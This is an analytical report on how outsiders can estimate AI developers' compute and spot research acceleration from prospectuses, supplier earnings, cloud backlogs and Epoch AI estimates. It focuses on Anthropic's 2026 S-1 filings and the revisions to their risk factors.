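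Whether a seller names its customer depends a lot on the seller's size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and identified 18 relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Akamai, which runs networks and cloud services, disclosed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic because the yearly amount equals about 39% of its revenue. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Google's contract is about ten times as large, but the yearly amount equals only about 4% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which calls the customer "a private company". Amazon names Anthropic even though the contract is a small share of its revenue, but it also owns a very large stake in the company.

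Counterparty disclosures therefore often show outsiders a developer's deals with small and medium-sized suppliers, but its biggest contracts can't be distinguished in the accounts of Google and Microsoft. A developer could make its expansion less visible by buying from the largest sellers.

### Why the totals range from $518 billion to $895 billion

In the fall of 2026, news reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, partly because Anthropic left the total blank in the S-1 it published on October 26 and journalists had to work out their own. The filing's categories also overlap, so adding them together can count some deals twice, as Global Data Center Hub warned. Anthropic first gave a total in its amendment of November 2.

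| Total | Document and report | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported September 29 (KSL) | Deals with six partners, including chip leases and the SpaceX maximum | About 80% is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | S-1, October 26 (Forlini) | $417 billion of deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 | Includes an estimate that Anthropic keeps out of its commitments table |
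| $630 billion | S-1, October 26 (Tully) | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases | 70% is non-cancelable |
| Up to $750 billion | S-1, October 26 (Kahn) | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Much of the cloud spending is payable regardless of use |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, November 2 (Rijo) | Purchase commitments and leases, including deals signed after September 30 | $213.8 billion is conditional or terminable |
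| $900.9 billion | Amendment, November 10 (EconoTimes) | Purchase and lease obligations, updated | $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 |

The $518 billion is the sum of what Anthropic might pay Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD. The first four account for $414 billion, or 80%, which Anthropic mostly can't cancel. Tully's total includes $441 billion that can't be canceled. The two totals differ by $112 billion, but their fixed amounts differ by only $27 billion.

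The November total is still much larger without the conditional and terminable deals, at about $682 billion. Bigger minimums with the three main clouds explain little of the gap. Google's and Microsoft's together rose by about $24 billion from the September draft, and Amazon's stayed at $110 billion. Most of the gap must come from new deals and from contracts outside the narrower lists, such as data center leases and deals with smaller cloud companies.

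Some totals also include deals that Anthropic had not finished negotiating. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, broke down a $750 billion figure from the draft prospectus and found up to $150 billion of such deals. Articles can also misdate deals. Forlini's article dates the signing of the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, but the company's purchase commitments and unstarted leases together came to no more than about $105 billion at that point. Anyone who used that date would think that Anthropic had made the larger commitment several months before it did.

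An outsider who compares a September total with a November one could easily see a sudden rush for compute, when part of the increase comes from a change in what people were counting. Following one category through successive filings is safer, and following a single contract is better still.

### Ordering before demand is known

Managers order compute before they know how much they will need, so they must choose a forecast to plan for. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecast range, meaning it sees about a 90% chance that growth will be higher.

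We can see how cautious this is with a standard operations research model that weighs the cost of ordering one unit too many against the cost of ordering one too few. Ordering at the 10th percentile makes sense only if an extra unit costs the company nine times as much as a missing one. That ratio isn't absurd for Anthropic, because ordering far too much could bankrupt it, while a shortage means losing some sales or renting expensive chips at short notice.

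A company that follows this rule will often run short of compute, even when it has made no mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past. An outsider should expect such a company to sign long contracts for a cautious minimum and rent the rest at high prices, whether or not its research is speeding up.

The rule also weakens the link between what managers think about research and what they order. Suppose they come to believe there is a 50% chance that a research loop will push the company's needs above anything in their old forecast. The old forecast still covers the other 50%, so the 10th percentile of the new forecast is only the 20th percentile of the old one. A large change of mind about research would then increase firm orders fairly modestly. It would be more likely to show up in cheap options, such as buildings without chips, or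 later in short rentals.

Sales have a stronger effect, because revenue already earned raises even a pessimistic forecast. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, and its run-rate revenue grew by about as much between the start of the year and May. By November, the company had $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, close to its annualized third-quarter revenue. Without further growth, it could nearly cover those commitments if it had no other costs.

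The later commitments are harder to explain as caution. The $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, more than two and a half times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. For the company to pay that comfortably, even a bad 2029 would have to be far better than 2026. Some of these commitments are conditional, and Anthropic may be able to renegotiate others, but managers clearly expected a great deal of growth.

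Having more money also changes how much a company orders. Sean calculates that Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September. A company with that much in reserve can survive a bigger mistake than it could a year earlier, so it can plan for an outcome better than the 10th percentile of its forecast. Its orders would then rise even if the forecast stayed the same.

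### Research or customers?

A compute contract normally doesn't specify what the buyer will do with the chips. The same cluster can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, and the supplier gets the same payment either way. Unless the developer has no customers, as with SSI, a new contract could be entirely for research, entirely for customers or anything in between.

One way around this is to compare compute spending with revenue. If a developer starts giving much more compute to its own AI researchers, its compute spending should grow faster than its revenue. Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026, when compute and infrastructure expense rose 77% and revenue rose 47%. The company spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

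Anthropic attributed the jump in spending to having bought so much short-term compute at higher prices. It didn't publish the price difference, but we can work out how large it would need to be. At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on compute in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, the higher price explains the whole difference. That is a premium of about 50%, or somewhat more after allowing for the short-term compute Anthropic was already renting in the second quarter. A premium of that size is plausible for chips rented at short notice during a shortage, so the jump in spending is weak evidence that research was taking a larger share of Anthropic's compute.

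## What do suppliers' results and cloud companies' spending reveal?

When an AI developer orders more compute, other companies have to build it, and most of them are publicly traded and report results every quarter. An outsider can look for the developer's orders in those results even if neither party has announced the contract. But each company combines orders from many customers in its results, and an outsider usually can't separate them.

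### Following an order up the chain

Suppose Anthropic signs up for more capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft buys servers from manufacturers that build them around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs those chips but pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that each chip also needs, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. TSMC or a packaging specialist then joins the processor and the memory into a single part.

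Broadcom helps Google design its chips and supplies the hardware. Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house, so orders for them don't raise an outside designer's sales the way orders for Nvidia chips do.

Microsoft publishes its capital expenditure and its backlog. Nvidia and Broadcom report quarterly revenue and forecast the next quarter's, and the memory makers give quarterly results and some guidance. TSMC publishes its revenue every month. A large enough order would raise all these numbers. Growth at Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC and Micron would then be one piece of evidence rather than four, because it would all come from the same chips.

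The signal also gets weaker further up the supply chain. TSMC makes chips for phones and PCs as well, and its monthly revenue is erratic. It fell 17.7% in June 2025 and rose 22.5% in July. Micron, a memory maker, had already agreed prices and volumes by December 2025 for all the high-bandwidth memory it could supply in 2026, so a developer that placed a surprise order the next month couldn't have changed how much of it Micron shipped that year.

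### What Nvidia publishes

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter and about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of that. Secwatch.observer's automated summary of the results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), splits the data center figure into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Neither figure shows which developers used the chips.

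Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers reflect expected demand further into the future. Nvidia reported that these commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, with about two-thirds of the July total for later fiscal years. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia hears about the plans of almost every large buyer, so the increase is good evidence that buyers as a group expect to need far more compute.

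It is weaker evidence than the tripling suggests, though, because Nvidia may have been securing scarce memory before its rivals could. Memory made up more than half of the commitments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia can also cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places firm orders.

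Some of Nvidia's sales don't depend on a developer's order. As of July, Nvidia had committed to spend $36 billion on cloud services from companies that buy its chips, an amount that falls as other customers take the capacity. The commitment encourages cloud companies to buy chips before they have found anyone to use them, so Nvidia's revenue can rise before developers' demand does.

US companies must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name it. One direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers, according to the definitions in *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts. The 16% customer could therefore be a manufacturer filling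 orders for several cloud companies, each of which rents to several developers.

Nvidia's written comments are sometimes more helpful than its percentages. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. In August 2026, Nvidia said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that several were now expanding at once. If so, outsiders could attribute a jump in Nvidia's sales to one developer more safely in 2025 than they can now.

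Nvidia has also named OpenAI directly, disclosing that in August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a site in Ohio. The site is to supply about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. An outsider can learn more about OpenAI's plans from this disclosure than from Nvidia's revenue, but it shows an expectation about 2028 and later, which OpenAI could hold without any recent change in its research.

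### How a developer's order disappears in the total

When a developer increases its orders, a supplier's total sales rise by the percentage increase multiplied by the developer's share of those sales. Epoch AI estimated that the world's working computing capacity was equivalent to roughly 16 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Its later estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, or about 7% of that total. If Anthropic also accounted for 7% of a supplier's sales and raised its orders by half, the supplier's total sales would rise by less than 4%.

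This is a little too low, because a fast-growing developer takes a larger share of new chips than of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so it added about 980,000 in 2025. If the world's working total tripled that year, as total chip stocks did, it grew by about 10.7 million. Anthropic's share of the new compute was therefore about 9%. If it raised its orders by half, a supplier's total would increase by 4.6%, or about $5 billion a quarter at Nvidia's latest data center revenue.

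Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for that quarter, plus or minus 2%, and its actual revenue was $7.8 billion higher. Its forecast was off by 7% even though it can see its own order book. An outsider who can't see it has little chance of spotting an extra $5 billion, especially as the new orders would probably arrive over several quarters. Spread over four, they would add about $1.25 billion to each quarter's growth, and Nvidia's revenue grew by $19.6 billion in the latest quarter.

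Even the number of weeks in a quarter can have a larger effect. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which would be an increase of 12%. But secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. The forecast therefore implies that weekly revenue will grow by only about 4%.

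If a supplier's results routinely differ from expectations by 7%, a developer must account for about 14% of the supplier's sales before a 50% increase in its orders stands out. Anthropic probably accounts for well under 14% of Nvidia's sales, because about half of its capacity at the end of 2025 used Amazon's chips and much of the rest used Google's.

OpenAI might exceed it. It relied mainly on Nvidia and added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Nvidia had supplied around 65% of all AI compute sold by the end of that year. If Nvidia supplied the same share of that year's new compute, OpenAI was using about a fifth of Nvidia's output. A 50% increase in OpenAI's demand would then add 10% to Nvidia's data center sales, or more than $10 billion a quarter, if it came all at once. An outsider would probably notice the rise but would still have to work out who caused it.

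### Broadcom's $10 billion customer

A large order is easier to see at a smaller or more specialized supplier. On September 4, 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI hardware. The order stood out because Broadcom's AI revenue for the quarter it had just reported was $5.2 billion. Tan didn't name the buyer.

Many analysts and journalists concluded that the customer was OpenAI. This was reasonable because OpenAI was developing a chip with Broadcom, and the Financial Times reported that week that production would start in 2026. On October 13, the two companies announced a partnership to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips, but Broadcom executive Charlie Kawwas said on CNBC the same day that OpenAI was not the $10 billion customer.

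Tan named Anthropic as the customer on December 11, fourteen weeks after he disclosed the order. Anthropic was buying complete racks of Google's Ironwood chips and had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware for delivery in late 2026. Anthropic and Google had given a clue in October, when they announced that Anthropic would use up to a million of Google's chips. But the announcement presented Google as the supplier, so outsiders could connect it with Broadcom only if they knew how Google's chips reach their users.

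The mistake mattered because the order was worth more than the $6.8 billion that Anthropic, the real buyer, reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025. Anyone who attributed the order to OpenAI would have overestimated OpenAI's expansion and missed one of the clearest signs of Anthropic's. Most outsiders made this mistake even though they had the right amount from a reliable source within months of the order.

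Broadcom still leaves names out of its filings. Cape Fear Advisors found that when Broadcom guaranteed debt used to finance Anthropic's chips in 2026, it called the beneficiary "a customer" in its SEC filing, while the press release about the financing named Anthropic. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, announced a deal with Anthropic in April 2026, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but a July search of its SEC filings from that year found no mention of Anthropic. Searching only the filings can therefore miss names that a company has published elsewhere.

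Customer percentages can still be useful when outsiders know who the main customers are. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI used this to work out that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year with CoreWeave at that point. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave was already public, but CoreWeave had delivered only part of the capacity.

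### Cloud companies' backlog and capital spending

A cloud company's backlog can jump when a developer signs a long contract. In September 2025, Oracle reported a backlog (formally, "remaining performance obligations") of $455 billion, up from $138 billion three months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that OpenAI had signed a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion, which would account for nearly all of the increase. In January 2026, Microsoft itself told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

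Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion on September 30, 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of it. If Anthropic increased that minimum by half, the backlog would grow by about 10%, which an outsider might notice. But the minimum covers ten years, while a research loop might need more compute within months. A developer that used more cloud capacity this month without signing a longer contract would add nothing to the backlog.

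Cloud companies' capital expenditure covers what they build for AI developers and for everyone else. Epoch AI expected total AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, with the largest cloud and internet companies' spending growing by about 70% a year, or about 14% a quarter. A developer with 9% of new compute that raised its orders by half would add less than five percentage points to that growth, perhaps spread over a year or more of construction. The companies also plan for their own products and for customers they haven't found yet, so their spending can grow by more than any developer has ordered.

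A weak quarter can be just as misleading. Microsoft's capital expenditure fell short of $50 billion in its latest results, and the company told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other firms was arriving late. An outsider who saw only the lower figure might think that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted less compute, when the suppliers were behind schedule. Companies can also shift spending from purchases to leases. At the end of September, Amazon had $165 billion of leases that hadn't started and aren't reflected in its capital expenditure to date.

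### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) get most of their compute from their parent companies, so they don't need to raise their own money and seldom sign large public contracts. The parents are all publicly traded, so they report every quarter, and auditors check their annual accounts. But no parent publishes a separate figure for its lab's compute.

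Alphabet, Google's parent, comes closest to publishing a research budget. It reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. This expense rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, nearly 30% above the 2025 quarterly average. A sustained rise is some evidence that Google is spending more on AI research. But the figure combines researchers' pay with compute and includes philanthropy, legal costs and some fines, so a legal settlement could also raise it.

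Alphabet's capital expenditure is harder to interpret, because much of it serves Google's cloud customers. One of the largest is Anthropic, a rival of DeepMind, so Google might build more data centers because Anthropic placed a large order.

Meta uses large AI models to choose what its users see, including the advertisements that fund its other work. In early 2025 it expected most of that year's capital expenditure to go to this core business, not to generative AI. Epoch AI shows that this still leaves the split of Meta's AI spending very uncertain. If 70% of the total spending was on AI and the core business took 51% of the total, recommendation systems might have used only 30% of the AI spending. If the core business took more, their share could have been far higher.

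SpaceX gives outsiders better information about its hardware, because it reports the capacity of its Colossus data centers. However, its AI segment includes the social network X, and the company also rents capacity to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million were available to its own lab, SpaceXAI. A further expansion of Colossus could give more compute to SpaceXAI or to its competitors.

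A parent company can also give its lab more compute without buying anything. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If Google raised this to 69% by taking chips from other uses, DeepMind's compute would increase by half, while Nvidia's sales, Broadcom's orders and Alphabet's capital expenditure could all stay the same. An independent developer such as Anthropic would have to rent the extra capacity or take it from paying customers. A sudden increase in research may therefore be hardest to detect at the labs with the most thoroughly reported finances.

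### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

Epoch AI combines these partial records into estimates for five developers. It gives each uncertain input a range, then runs the calculation many times with different values from those ranges. The result is a median and a 90% interval, which Epoch AI thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025, allowing for rounding and for doubt about what the figure covers. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, since installation takes time, and converts the power into H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI also divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by likely rental prices. The two methods give similar results, 1.74 million and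 1.64 million H100-equivalents, even though they use very different kinds of evidence.

The Google estimate requires more guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69%, or 3.4 million, were running. It splits these about equally between the cloud business and internal uses, then assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve its Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the internal half. This gives DeepMind a total of about 1.58 million. Google disclosed the equal split, but the 35% and 57% are Epoch AI's judgments.

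| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and an estimated share |
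| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's statements about its data centers |

The Anthropic figure depends on an OpenAI memo to its investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked, Epoch AI widened the range. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI's estimate that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents offers some support for the memo.

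These estimates are good enough to show that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but they are less useful for detecting changes. For example, a figure for DeepMind 50% above the central estimate, about 2.4 million, would still be inside the 90% interval. Growth is easier to estimate when a developer reports the same measure every year, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that only OpenAI has directly disclosed its power capacity over time.

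Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. It also finds, from reported figures, that research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute that year, a smaller share than in 2024. Compute for serving users therefore grew faster than research compute, so the growth in total compute overstates the growth in research compute.

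## What does a developer's own securities filing disclose, and what does it omit?

Outsiders have to estimate most developers' compute from other companies' records, but a developer that wants to sell shares to the public must publish its own accounts and describe its business and its risks at length. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026 and amended it three times over the next 22 days. The most direct evidence about its research appeared in a single risk factor, which changed twice in 15 days.

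### What the law asks for

SEC rules require a company filing an S-1 to describe its business, name its directors and largest shareholders, explain how it will use the money it raises, and supply accounts checked by an outside auditor. Managers must also discuss the results, including any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or costs. A separate risk factors section lists what could make the shares a bad investment. None of the standard items requires the company to disclose how fast its research is progressing.

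Whether a developer must raise the subject anyway depends largely on materiality. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988, it explained that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A research loop could therefore be material even if managers thought it fairly unlikely, because it could transform the company's prospects.

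But a company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. It has to disclose what the SEC's rules require, plus anything needed to keep its statements from misleading investors. A developer that has written nothing about the pace of its research is freer to stay silent when that pace changes than one that has called it steady.

Investors who sue over a false statement in an S-1 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Investors can recover at most the offering price of their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, so total recovery would be capped at about $58 billion to $64 billion.

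Companies warn about nearly everything in these filings because a specific warning helps them defend against a later lawsuit. Anthropic's list includes both the technology's "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and Amodei's reputation, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One warning in a list that long is weak evidence that the company expects the event to happen.

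Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The imbalance arises because an S-1 is meant to inform investors, so harm to the public belongs in it only if it would also hurt shareholders.

The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Lawyers therefore have a reason to check every "may" and "could" in a risk factor, and a change from one of these words to the past tense can be informative.

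Some omissions have ordinary explanations. The accounts in the October 26 version stopped at June 30, and a few people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that 26 days was too little time to prepare full results to S-1 standard, and expected them in the next amendment. That amendment included them a week later. Rijo notes that no auditor had checked these interim figures.

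### How much of the spending is research?

Anthropic's S-1 lists the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion and the cost of research as $9.7 billion, about four times as much. The research figure must include costs other than compute, presumably researchers' pay above all, because it exceeds the company's total compute expense for the same period. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense as $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half.

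An outsider can roughly correct the ratio by assuming that the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was all compute and that research used all the remaining compute. Research compute would then be about $6.5 billion, or about 2.7 times serving compute instead of 4 times.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The cost of serving customers probably includes some things that aren't compute, such as support staff and payment fees, which would leave more compute for research. But some compute may fall outside both categories. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss in Rijo's account imply total operating costs of about $17.0 billion for the half-year, so the two categories leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else. A developer that treats free use of its chatbot as a marketing cost would include the cost of the chips that serve those users in this remainder.

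Shared hardware makes the division harder still, because accountants need a rule for splitting the bill, which might be based on hours of use or on the capacity each team has reserved. They also have to decide how to assign the cost of chips that sit idle in case demand jumps. These choices can matter a lot when one category is much smaller than the other. If Anthropic reclassified $1 billion of its research costs as serving costs, the 4-to-1 ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1 without any change in how the chips were used.

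A change in the ratio from one quarter to the next would be better evidence than its level, as long as the company kept its allocation rule the same. A high level shows only that Anthropic spends heavily on research, which it did well before AI systems could do much of the work. Rapid growth in total compute spending wouldn't by itself indicate a research loop either. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces that spending from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a research loop would be noticeable only if it pushed spending well above this trend.

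Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in its half-year accounts, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue its convertible notes because its shares had become more valuable. The difference between the two losses therefore had nothing to do with research or compute.

### Anthropic as its own customer

According to *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), the S-1 also discloses that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value of that use exceeded the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock compensation, for the first time.

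Internal use grew about 250-fold from January to September, doubling about once a month, while compute and infrastructure expense only about tripled between the first quarter and the third. If a dollar's worth of Claude cost Anthropic as much to supply in September as in January, internal use can have taken up no more than a percent or two of its compute in January, because a larger amount, multiplied by 250, would have exceeded its September capacity. Perhaps the starting share was tiny, or Claude became much cheaper to run. Either way, one of the largest changes in how Anthropic used its computers is almost invisible in its compute and infrastructure expense.

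Neely stresses that the list-price figure is notional, since Anthropic doesn't pay list price to use its own models. The figure doesn't measure what the usage cost or how much useful work it produced, and he considers the second number more important. An engineer who leaves a hundred agents running overnight adds a lot to the total even if most of their output is discarded. The total can also rise when staff switch from a cheap model to an expensive one, and some of the usage presumably comes from sales, finance and legal staff.

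A research loop would almost certainly produce a rise like this one, but a company that let its staff use a much-improved coding agent without limits might see something similar. The figure is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic was automating a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that its research was speeding up. No accounting standard requires a developer to value its internal use, so Anthropic can drop the number from later reports or change how it calculates it.

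### Three versions of one warning

Anthropic changed the risk factor in its S-1 about the speed of its own AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording in the original filing and the first two amendments.

| Date of filing | Would Anthropic notice an acceleration? | Has it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research? |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify one until afterward | No warning that it was about to |
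| November 2 | It had failed to identify one until afterward in the past | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | Same admission as on November 2 | It had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The admission on November 2 was about the past, so the missed acceleration may well have happened before the company filed the first version. If so, the change from "may" to "has" is not evidence of anything that happened in the lab that week, and an outsider who dated the acceleration by the new wording would have placed it too late. The change looks like a correction that securities lawyers make when a warning describes a known event as a possibility, though Anthropic gave no reason for it.

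In the third version, Anthropic reported a new judgment and dropped a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow.

### What the threshold means

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans to adopt as its models become more capable. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic invoked, is a doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

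A doubling means making "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring at the baseline pace. Anthropic has to compare its current pace with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, since hiring more researchers or buying more compute could speed up progress too. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

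The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. If AI lets each researcher write four times as much code but every experiment still waits a week for chips, progress might be only slightly faster. The threshold is therefore harder to meet than many claims about productivity suggest.

The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, so it can take effect before the company has measured one. It includes expected doublings because much of the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind them is over, so safeguards that depended on those results would come too late to cover it.

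On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a system card is the report that accompanies a new model). In it, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go.

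Anthropic had reasons to make the determination even if the evidence was thin, which limits how far an outsider can trust it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An investor who accepts that plan would see faster research as good news, even though it appears under the heading of risk.

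Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to plans such as recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behavior by people and AI systems. A false claim could bring a lawsuit, though an expectation is harder to attack in court than a measurement. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but a company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that would change how investors understood it.

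The determination is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's managers expected AI to double the pace of its progress. It is weaker evidence that the pace had already doubled, which Anthropic was careful not to claim. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

### Would the accounts alone have shown it?

Between the November 2 and November 10 versions of the filing, Anthropic went from saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying that it had met it. This change appeared only in the risk factors. The latest results in both versions were for the quarter that ended on September 30, and the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments rose by less than 1%.

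The third-quarter results showed no sign of a research breakthrough. They might even have suggested the opposite, because sales growth had slowed and Anthropic had made an operating loss. The company blamed the loss on expensive short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

The figure for internal use of Claude would have been the best numerical clue, but it comes from outside the standard financial statements. A reader could have inferred from it that Anthropic's staff depended heavily on AI. They couldn't have told whether this use had doubled the pace of progress, because that requires a baseline and a measure of capability, which accounts don't contain.

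Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it then because Anthropic was selling shares and had to keep its prospectus accurate. Without the offering, the public might not have learned of it until Anthropic's next risk report. A filing can therefore reveal a change in research, but the disclosure is likely to be a sentence that lawyers have revised, and an outsider has to compare successive versions of the filing to find it.

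### OpenAI's accounts came out without the text

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak. The writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year against revenue of $13.07 billion, which left it with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was far larger, at $60.4 billion.

These accounts are more reliable than Anthropic's third-quarter results in that an auditor had checked them, but their headline figures reveal little about research. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. OpenAI has also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, so this amount doesn't measure compute spending alone, and the compute it covers could have been used to train models or to serve customers.

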